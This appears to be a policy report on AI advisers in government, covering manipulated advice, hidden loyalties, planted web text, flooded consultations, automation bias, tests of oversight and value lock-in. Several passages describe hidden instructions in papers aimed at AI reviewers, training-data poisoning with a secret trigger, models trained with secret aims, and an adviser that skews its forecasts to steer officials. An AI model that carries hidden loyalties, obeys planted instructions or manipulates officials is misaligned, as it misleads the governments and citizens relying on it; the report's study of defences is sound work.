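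Even a well-meant change to a chatbot can alter its political answers for millions of people at once. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) compares ChatGPT's answers before and after the November midterms. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to questions seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. About a week after the vote, none did, and ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. An innocent explanation is that the election was over and the researchers now asked whom people should have voted for. But if a ministry's AI supplier made a similar change, the ministry might not notice that the advice it received had changed too.

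Owners could also sell influence over the advice. Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports an experiment by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Mount Sinai. They placed a product description, labelled as an advert, above a medical question. Across 12 models, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 35.0% to 47.6%. In four combinations of model and case, it rose from 0% to 100%. The same method would be easy to try with a lobbyist's leaflet, although choosing a tax policy is very different from choosing between medically acceptable drugs.

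### Hidden loyalties

A more worrying possibility is a hidden loyalty, where a developer, or somebody else with access to the training process, trains a model to serve one company, politician or state while appearing impartial. Publishing the model's instructions would not reveal the loyalty, because it would be in the weights the model learned in training. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes this danger mainly as a way for a small group to seize power. A policy adviser that secretly favoured its maker, as in Shulman's example of the legislator, would be a less conspicuous form of the same danger.

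There is no public evidence that any commercial model has a hidden loyalty. The Grok incidents came to light because the changes were crude, and the one in May affected conversations that had nothing to do with politics. A carefully hidden loyalty would be much harder to detect. If it affected one question in 1,000, an inspector who asked 500 random questions would have a 39% chance of asking at least one affected question (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 questions, and the inspector would still have to recognise the answer as disloyal. Inspectors would need far fewer questions if they asked about subjects where somebody has a motive to influence the answers, such as the maker's own business.

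### Text planted for machines to read

Outsiders can manipulate an AI system's advice without having access to the model. They can publish text that a developer later uses for training or that the system finds when it searches the web.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers concluded that they were aimed at AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. In a later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers and cited Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, usually with a warning. The researchers found that the sites appeared mainly in answers to obscure questions that reliable sources barely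 covered.

Their explanation is reassuring for well-known topics but less so for policy, where a planned rent scheme in one town or an amendment to a fisheries bill may have only a handful of web pages about it. A firm that wanted to influence an AI adviser could add ten more quite cheaply.

Planted text can also contain instructions. Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they read as text, and they sometimes follow instructions that appear in a document. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, some in white text on a white background. Someone responding to a government consultation could similarly hide an instruction for the AI system to describe their proposal as popular.

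Tampering with a model's training takes more effort, but perhaps less than people assumed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a secret phrase, at every model size they tested. Training a model to favour a particular policy would probably be harder.

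### Flooded consultations

Governments ask the public for comments partly to learn how many people hold a view, which gives campaigners a reason to fake them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. The broadband industry, which supported the repeal, had paid for 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed it had submitted 7.7 million.

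Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received, and people who tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. In a hypothetical case where 40% of the other 809 comments and all 1,001 machine-written ones supported a proposal, the reported support would rise from 40% to 73%.

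Fake participants can also join ordinary discussions. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, before the forum's moderators exposed the project in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the accounts' persuasive tactics. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China, but doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

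A tool that summarises public opinion from millions of Reddit posts, like the one Liu and colleagues tested, would count fake posts along with real ones unless somebody removed them. A flood of fake comments could therefore change the summary a minister reads, even if the comments persuaded no human reader. Governments can limit the damage by verifying who has responded to a consultation, and by using consultations to collect arguments and random samples of citizens to measure support.

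### Disclosure, audits and rival advisers

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does very little to make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label reflects what EU law has required of chatbots since August 2026. Nearly all participants already knew they were talking to an AI. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar result for written messages in the United States.

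Showing people the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to conceal its aim, cut the shift to 6.3 points. A plain warning may not be enough, since in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. The results may differ because people mind a concealed aim more than an open one, or because facts about conspiracies are harder to dismiss than arguments about policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't say which mattered.

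Governments should still insist on seeing an adviser's full instructions, because this takes little effort and would expose changes like those made to Grok. But a dishonest owner can publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be auditable. Disclosing the instructions also can't reveal a hidden loyalty or a planted web page.

Independent audits can find some of what disclosure misses if the auditors have enough access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A government that buys its adviser through an ordinary commercial interface has only the fourth team's level of access. An audit also covers one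 version of a model, and suppliers change versions often. Shulman's condition that rival parties must be able to verify an adviser's honesty therefore depends on access that most buyers don't have.

Consulting rival AI advisers is the easiest remedy to adopt, and the drug advert experiment suggests that it could work. Google's models shifted by 22 to 35 percentage points towards the advertised drug, while Anthropic's shifted by between −4 and 9. A doctor who gave both companies' models the same question and advert would often have got different answers, which would have been a reason to look closer. Rival advisers are much less useful when they read the same planted pages. A minister may also follow whichever adviser is more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found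 Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Shorter briefs might also help. A ministry could limit each brief to a dozen claims, each with a source, since the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people by making many claims. A shorter brief may be just as persuasive, because in *Just the Facts* a chatbot that wrote half as much had about the same effect. The main benefit is that staff could check every claim before the minister reads it.

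### The missing experiment

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a member of the public, working alone on an issue they weren't responsible for. Officials may be harder to influence because they know more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. Officials also have colleagues who would object. But they may also be easier to influence, because they ask for advice intending to use it and often have to act quickly.

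To test whether AI advice can manipulate people, governments could give teams of serving officials a realistic but fictional decision to make. The test could follow *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which people chose a book with the help of a search engine or an AI system after the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the products as sponsored. In a policy version, each team would choose among five housing schemes, and the organisers would pick one at random for the adviser to favour secretly. If the adviser had no influence, teams would choose the favoured scheme 20% of the time, however good or bad the individual schemes were.

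The organisers would split the teams into five groups. One would get an honest adviser, one an honest adviser that had read planted documents, and three an adviser with hidden instructions. Of those three, one would also get a rival adviser and another would see the instructions. The organisers would record each team's first preference, to measure flattery, and its final choice after staff had discussed the advice. They would need roughly 140 teams in each group to reliably detect a rise from 20% to 35% in the share choosing the favoured scheme. At three officials per team, that is about 2,100 officials, so several governments would probably have to run the experiment together. If teams with a rival adviser chose the favoured scheme about 20% of the time and teams without one chose it much more often, every ministry that uses an AI adviser would have good reason to pay for a second.

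## Whether officials can check the advice and refuse it

Even if nobody has tampered with an AI adviser, officials who can't judge its advice may be in charge only in name. At a banking conference in July 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI described an extreme case involving a hypothetical future model, ChatGPT-7. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he asked what would happen if the president "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" but can't really understand it either. He imagined facing the same choice at OpenAI and handing the company over to the model.

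Altman said that following the system might be right in each case, but that society would still have moved much of its decision-making to something it doesn't fully understand, without anybody intending harm. In this scenario the president keeps every legal power, including the power to refuse the system's advice, but no longer has a good reason to use it.

### The comparison with chess

The idea came from chess. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a person choosing from a computer's suggested moves could beat either a person or a computer alone. This advantage lasted for years, though Altman said it lasted two or three months, after which the person only made the computer's play worse. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters also had computers. But Altman is right about the outcome, since a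 person who overrules one of today's best programs will nearly always weaken its play.

Suppose an official reviews 100 recommendations, catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If 20 are bad, the review stops 12 bad recommendations and 4 good ones. If only 2 are bad, it stops about one bad recommendation and five good ones. The official is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second the review does more harm than good unless a bad recommendation does over four times as much harm as a good one does good.

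Unlike chess, though, politics has no agreed definition of winning. In the tax example, "cannot do better" has no meaning until somebody decides how much weight to give the poorest fifth. A president could accept every forecast and still refuse the recommendation because it gives the poorest too little weight. People can also test a chess program over thousands of games, while a government rarely learns what would have happened under the option it rejected.

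These differences protect the president's role only if the recommendation is conditional, like the one proposed for the tax example. Otherwise the president can't tell whether a disagreement is about facts, where the AI is probably correct, or about values, where the president has the right to decide.

### How control becomes empty

Officials can lose real control long before AI is that capable, most obviously because they have too little time. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). A ministerial brief might contain 40 factual claims, about as many as the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made in one conversation. At ten minutes a claim, checking them all would take nearly seven hours.

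*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also summarises research on aviation, medicine and the military in which people under mental strain were especially likely to skip checking a machine's advice. It adds that language models explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible. Both effects could make a minister less likely to check a well-written AI brief late at night.

Fear of blame can also stop officials from refusing. Shulman's argument about blame concerned ministers, but junior officials may be in a worse position. They are clearly at fault if they overrule the system and turn out to be wrong, but they can also be blamed for approving bad advice because they signed off on it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration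 of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes them as people who can be punished but have no real discretion.

Policymakers who leave research, analysis and drafting to language models may gradually lose the skill to check the models' advice, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. Some of the best direct evidence comes from medicine. Before four Polish clinics introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the aid. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. A similar decline among policy officials would be harder to notice, because nobody counts the flaws they miss.

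Some advice is too complex to assess, and an explanation may not help. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), experiments have found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much. Explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A councillor can easily check a claim that £10 million divided by 300 flats is about £33,000 each, but checking a forecast that combines hundreds of housing trials might take as long as making one. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which fluent AI help with office work left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

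### What experiments with officials and others found

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads them to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the tool's design and whether users have to answer for the result.

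Officials don't simply obey algorithms, however. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, researchers gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants, who in the last experiment were 1,345 civil servants, followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, members of the public were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants didn't show this bias, perhaps because a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had just made them alert to it.

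Another experiment with 124 Dutch police officers found that they tended to follow an algorithm's advice when it confirmed what they already thought. If that is common, a high rate of refusal would be poor evidence of careful checking, because officials might reject good advice they dislike and accept bad advice that suits them. The advice in these experiments was also limited to short predictions, whereas a modern language model can produce a long argument for its recommendation.

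A newer experiment came closer to measuring whether people catch errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on an identification task with an AI aid. When the aid was wrong on easy items, the public had an estimated 18.2% chance of following it, compared with 8.3% for the cadets. Selection or training may therefore help, but even the cadets sometimes followed wrong advice on easy items, and few policy questions are easy.

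In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how much weight people give to different advisers. In their City Manager Game, 69 participants in a university course made 32 forecasts about city business, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. They wrote down a forecast, usually saw one or two recommended numbers, and then gave a final forecast. The screen attributed each recommendation to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

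The game gives no good evidence that people defer to advice just because it comes from an AI. A player who first forecasts 400 applications, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 530 has moved 65% of the way to the advice, which counts as a weight of 0.65. That was the estimated weight for the city's AI, compared with 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. But the margins of error overlap widely, and another way of averaging gives the human expert the highest weight, 0.44, and the city's AI the lowest, 0.38. When both AIs advised them, players gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight.

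The game also suggests that people may not bother to get a second opinion. In ten rounds, players had to type a code before a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters, but in 19.6% when it had ten characters and they had eight seconds, although they tried in 42%. Twenty of the 69 players never saw it. The tasks came in a fixed order, so the longer codes may not explain the whole decline. Still, a ministry that pays for a rival adviser should probably put its advice on the same page as the main adviser's.

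Always showing the official both forecasts also gives the main adviser a reason to distort its own. Suppose the best forecast is 800 evictions, and the main adviser expects the official to average its forecast with a rival's forecast of 900. By forecasting 700, the main adviser can bring the official to exactly 800. Liu and Sinchaisri prove that an adviser with a target for the official's estimate should offset the other source in this way. The same method works for a false target, so an adviser trying to make the official believe 600 could forecast 300.

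In their model, an adviser that can predict the rival's answer can hit its target if officials always consult the rival or never do. It does worst when it can't tell whether they will. Given the relative trust players showed in the game, its error would be largest if officials consulted the rival at random in about 58% of decisions. A government worried about a manipulative adviser could therefore choose at random which briefs get a second opinion, without telling the adviser. Random selection matters less if the rival's answers are hard to predict.

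### Errors that reached publication

Invented sources are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anybody can search for a title. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, on its system of penalties for jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, which is only partly reassuring, because they may not have depended much on the evidence.

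Other governments have had similar problems. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited several studies that didn't exist. Later that year, Canadian journalists found at least 15 apparently invented citations in an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador. People can invent references too, so a false citation doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. In all three cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. The officials responsible could have refused the text, but nobody had checked the references, which takes a few minutes each.

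Checking the references would also miss advice that is accurate but slanted. In one test, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power. The model gave the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute in Zurich, and 0.58 when the same words were attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. An official who saw only one of these ratings would find no false statement.

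The American tariffs of April 2025 are harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether the government used AI advice. The tariff formula divided the US trade deficit in goods with a country by US imports from it and halved the result, and the minimum tariff was 10%. If a country sells the United States $100 million of goods and buys $20 million, the deficit is 80% of imports and the tariff is 40%. Poor countries that can't afford many American goods therefore faced some of the highest rates.

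The US Trade Representative's published version of the formula had two further terms, 4 and 0.25, which cancel out when multiplied. Brent Neiman, an economist whose research the office had cited, wrote that the second should have been about 0.95, which would have cut the calculated tariffs to roughly a quarter. Whether or not a chatbot supplied the formula, by consulting the economists they cited, officials could have learned that the 0.25 was disputed.

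### Safeguards, tested against these failures

Many governments respond to such risks by requiring a person to review an algorithm's output. Green surveyed 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. The policies can also make things worse, because a flawed system looks safe once somebody is reviewing it, and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails. Green proposed that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. AlgorithmWatch found the same weakness in more recent guidance. The guidance often tells officials to review AI output without explaining how, so an official who skims a brief and approves it has technically complied.

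Three newer proposals are more specific. Fourie and colleagues name five principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency, or CRAFT. Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. People must remain accountable, they must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the system must not damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from administrative law, which controls how legislatures give power to expert agencies. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but most of its lessons apply to other policies.

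Under the rigour principle, officials should check a model's claims against the original sources. That check would have caught the invented citations, but it works only if somebody has the time and the duty to do it. The accountability principle creates the duty by making a named person answer for each decision, but on its own it could produce another moral crumple zone. Schmitz and Bryson's version is better because it also requires that person to have real discretion. In practice, the person would need the authority to delay a decision while staff check the advice.

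To keep officials from losing their skills, Fourie and colleagues want governments to remain able to work without the model. Governments would need this ability even if the model never made a mistake, because a tool can be withdrawn. Redbox, an AI tool that the UK government built for its officials, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, and by October the government was closing it down. Schmitz and Bryson add that a bureaucracy benefits from having officials with different moral outlooks, who notice different problems and sometimes question an instruction or expose wrongdoing. If most officials relied on the same model, the government could lose that variety even if it kept all its staff.

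Complexity is the hardest failure to fix. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can verify an AI system's work without understanding how it works internally. For example, if a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents and see whether the list is right. They claim that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy, provided that laws and outputs stay readable. This is too optimistic about recommendations, because an official can't tell whether a five-year forecast of the effects of rent help is correct just by reading it.

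Courts face a similar problem with expert agencies. Judges often can't tell whether an air quality rule is scientifically right, so they check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests demanding the same of AI systems. Officials can test whether a stated reason is the real one. For example, if the main stated reason for a recommendation is one trial, they can remove that trial from the evidence and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was probably wrong. Caputo also hopes interpretability techniques will eventually give people a better view of an AI's real reasons than they have of a human official's.

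His most useful lesson for Altman's president is that legislatures delegate for limited purposes, under a clear guiding principle, and must be explicit when the question is major. He suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need human design or close human instruction. A president could apply this by accepting advice on hospital supplies because the system has a good record, but refusing to start a war on advice that nobody can explain. The president would sometimes reject advice that was right, but for decisions that can't be undone, that risk is probably worth accepting until people have better ways to check the advice.

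### What checking costs

AI saves officials time partly by reducing how much they read, so thorough checking cancels some of the saving. Experts took far longer to check Consult's sorting than Consult took to do it. Suppose an official needs 25 hours to write a brief unaided, and an AI adviser drafts one in minutes with 40 factual claims. If checking each claim takes ten minutes, the official still saves about 18 hours. But if the official also spends 20 hours looking for studies and options the draft left out, the job takes longer than it would have without AI.

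An official can save time by checking a random sample. Checking 10 of the 40 claims takes less than two hours, and if 4 of the 40 are false, the official has a 70% chance of finding at least one and can then send the whole brief back. If only one claim is false, the chance is 25%, so sampling catches careless work more reliably than a single decisive error. The official should always check the few claims on which the recommendation depends, and sample the rest.

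Checking costs little compared with most large policies. At £60 an hour, the full 27 hours would cost about £1,600. If that had only a 1% chance of preventing a £1 million mistake in the council's £10 million homelessness programme, the expected saving would be £10,000. The main constraint is the deadline. A council planning next year's budget can wait several days for its staff to finish checking, but a minister who has to make an announcement in the morning can't. Governments could therefore require full checks by default and let ministers skip them only in emergencies, with a public note of what had not been checked.

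One easy precaution is to have officials write down their preferred option and their reasons before they open the AI's brief. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. It might also make officials more attached to their first view, which would be a problem if they behave like the Dutch police officers. AlgorithmWatch argues that some friction is an essential part of democracy. That is a good reason to accept the extra work of useful checks, but it doesn't justify making officials fill in forms that nobody reads.

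### Testing control with planted bad advice

Governments could test whether officials control AI advice by planting bad recommendations in the officials' normal work. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. In a ministry, a small team would alter some of the AI adviser's briefs, record what officials did with them, and step in before anybody acted on the bad advice. Officials would know that these tests took place, but not when to expect them.

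The team would also have to record how often officials refused sound advice, since a ministry that refused all advice would catch every planted error. The figures in the table are invented.

| Planted bad advice that officials refuse | Sound advice that officials refuse | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | Officials can usually tell good advice from bad |
| 10% | 10% | They approve nearly everything |
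| 60% | 60% | They refuse often, but can't tell the difference |

About 50 planted briefs would give a useful estimate. If officials refused 40 of them, the true refusal rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The briefs should contain different kinds of error, such as an invented source, a forecast that is far too high, a missing option and a changed weight for the poorest households. Some should favour what the minister is known to want, because officials may find those the hardest to refuse. The team could also vary the deadline and ask some officials to write a brief without AI to see whether they still can.

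If a ministry caught nearly all the invented sources but hardly any of the missing options, it could keep using AI to draft briefs and have people list the options. If officials refused planted bad advice no more often than sound advice, even with plenty of time, they would already be in much the same position as Altman's president. The government should then stop treating their approval as a safeguard and limit the AI adviser to questions on which officials can tell a good answer from a bad one.

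## Whether reliance on AI advice would lock in values

A government that follows bad advice can usually change course once voters or officials notice the results. In value lock-in, one set of values becomes very hard to change for a long time, so noticing a mistake no longer leads to a correction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) adds that rival ideas gradually become marginal or disappear during lock-in.

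Lock-in is different from slow change. In 1959 Swiss men voted against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted for it. The change came very late, but its supporters could campaign the whole time and point to countries where women already voted. Under lock-in, nobody could run such a campaign, or nobody would think of it. Some values, such as opposition to slavery, should be hard to change, but lock-in is dangerous because people could fix their values before finding the mistakes in them.

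Reliance on AI could lock in values in four ways. Rulers could deliberately entrench an ideology, advice and public opinion could reinforce each other, many governments could use the same few models, and institutions could lose the ability to work without AI.

### Rulers who fix an ideology on purpose

Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of a ruling party that selects its leaders by a loyalty score and has an AI system push that score as high as possible. The highest scorers are people who really believe the party line, and who believe the new line when the party changes it. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Union while thinking much about it was terrible, but a party with a good enough loyalty test would have stopped his career early.

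Invented numbers can illustrate how much a better loyalty test could matter. Suppose 500 officials secretly want reform, and each must pass six loyalty checks to reach the top. If each check catches 20% of the remaining reformers, about 131 get through. If an AI system raises the catch rate to 70%, fewer than one gets through on average.

Shulman also thinks rulers could be influenced by their own methods. If Iran's clerics saw that some AI systems weakened people's faith and others strengthened it, they might quickly choose the second kind and use it themselves. They would then compete to appear the most devout, and the regime could become more extreme than any of them had intended.

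There is no data on whether AI can measure or produce sincere loyalty. The persuasion experiments suggest that the effect of one conversation fades, but a regime could repeat the conversation every day.

Despite these examples, Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public knowledge and that people will largely come to agree on facts, partly because hardly anybody wants a service that openly lies to them. Even the Soviet party newspaper claimed to be truthful, calling itself *Pravda*, or "truth". But people like news that confirms their views, and some may ask an AI system to protect their faith or politics from doubt. AI could also supply endless polished arguments for positions that few experts would defend. Shulman therefore expects AI to make public knowledge either much better or much worse. Even the good outcome wouldn't rule out value lock-in, because a society can have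 its facts right and still be unable to reconsider its values.

### Feedback between advice and opinion

Lock-in could also happen without anybody wanting it. Suppose a survey measures support for spending more on the poor, from 0 to 100. The public's average is 40, and the answers of a widely used model correspond to 60. In each round, people who consult the model move 30% of the way towards its view. The developer also retrains the model on what people say, which moves it 10% of the way towards the public's average. (All these figures are invented, and both moves start from the positions at the beginning of the round.)

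| Round | Public's average | Model's view | Gap between two people who started 40 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 51.8 | 56.1 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 55.6 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 6.7 |

The public and the model both eventually settle at 55, although nobody has learned anything new about poverty or taxes. The public covers 15 of the 20 points between them because it moves three times as fast as the model. Differences between people also shrink by 30% a round, to 17% of their original size after five rounds. If the model moved 30% of the way each round and people only 10%, both would settle at 45.

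The example leaves out most of what keeps people's opinions apart. People learn from their own lives, argue with each other, use different AI models or ignore AI advice altogether. If each person's experience pulled them 20% of the way back to their starting view after each round, differences between people would stop shrinking at about 45% of their original size. The example also shows only that people's views converge, whereas lock-in would require people to keep their views even when good evidence against those views turns up.

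Qiu and colleagues add the missing part, which is users' growing confidence in their opinions. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that rent control works. The developer trains the next version partly on such conversations, and the new version tells the user that rent control works. The user takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, although the chatbot has only repeated the user's opinion. The next round of training then includes the stronger opinion.

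In their mathematical version, people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy observations. Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives to each user's view, and *b* the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own view. If *n* × *a* × *b* is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right answer, but if it is above 1, they become ever more confident in a wrong one. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 on both sides are enough to push the product above 1.

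The result depends on how the weights change as the number of users grows. If the AI gave each of 100 users a weight of 1/100, people would have to trust it more than themselves before lock-in occurred. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users work against lock-in. They didn't measure the weights for a real chatbot.

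They also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The authority was supposed to be an expert but only summarised what the 100 believed. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one, they started evenly balanced and ended around 0.9. The arithmetic above can't produce this shift, because its result always falls between the two starting points. But the simulation is weak evidence about people, because one model played every part and its instructions specified how much to trust the authority.

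Qiu and colleagues' best evidence comes from 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They arranged the ideas from users' messages in a tree, from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

The variety of these ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the feedback theory predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two of the losses were statistically significant.

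Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened. People might ask about a narrower range of subjects without their opinions becoming less varied, for instance because they have learned which questions a chatbot answers well. The study gives some reason to suspect a feedback loop, but it didn't test whether anyone had become harder to persuade.

### Many governments using the same few models

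The philosopher Will MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that AI systems will advise heads of state and that a handful of companies decide how those systems behave. A few people within each company have most of the responsibility.

Suppose 20 governments each have an adviser with a 10% chance of missing a serious moral objection to a popular policy. If the advisers are independent, about two governments will miss the objection, and they can learn from the other 18. If all 20 governments use the same model, there is a 90% chance that none of them miss it and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but if every government makes the mistake, none has another country's example to learn from.

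Models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 30 requests to 42 models, wording each request five ways. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82 out of a maximum of 1, and answers to different wordings averaged 0.78. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested. Two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for answers from different models, so changing models adds some variety.

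Raw scores like these can mislead. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) points out that answers to the same question share a topic, and usually a length and style, whoever writes them. Comparisons with people who answered the same question are therefore more informative.

The similarity also seems to be growing. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that 18 models from 11 companies picked out of texts with those that human readers picked. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but only up to the level of agreement between readers. These results may not apply to policy advice, which is a very different task from picking sentences.

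*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored the political leanings of eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok's average was slightly conservative. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found more disagreement. All the models sided with Ukraine against Russia, but DeepSeek's model backed the Chinese government on four issues and Mistral's on two, while most others were critical of it. GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same position on every issue, so a government that upgrades from one to the other may not get a new point of view.

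*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The four models shared a bias, which the study attributes to training text that covers housing and youth unemployment far more than pensions and healthcare. GPT-4o and DeepSeek changed their budgets little between the two countries, even though the prompts described each country's circumstances. Spanish and German ministers who used either model might therefore get much the same advice.

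Models that give similar answers on questionnaires may not make similar choices in real decisions. Barmettler notes that no earlier study had tested whether they do. In his own test on Swiss referendums, some leading models voted very differently from others. Researchers have good evidence that models resemble each other, but no evidence yet that governments using them have become more alike.

### Institutions that can't work without AI

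People could also change their minds but no longer have the power to act on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens because citizens can vote and because governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, were autocracies that educated their people to build up the economy, and both later became democracies. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less.

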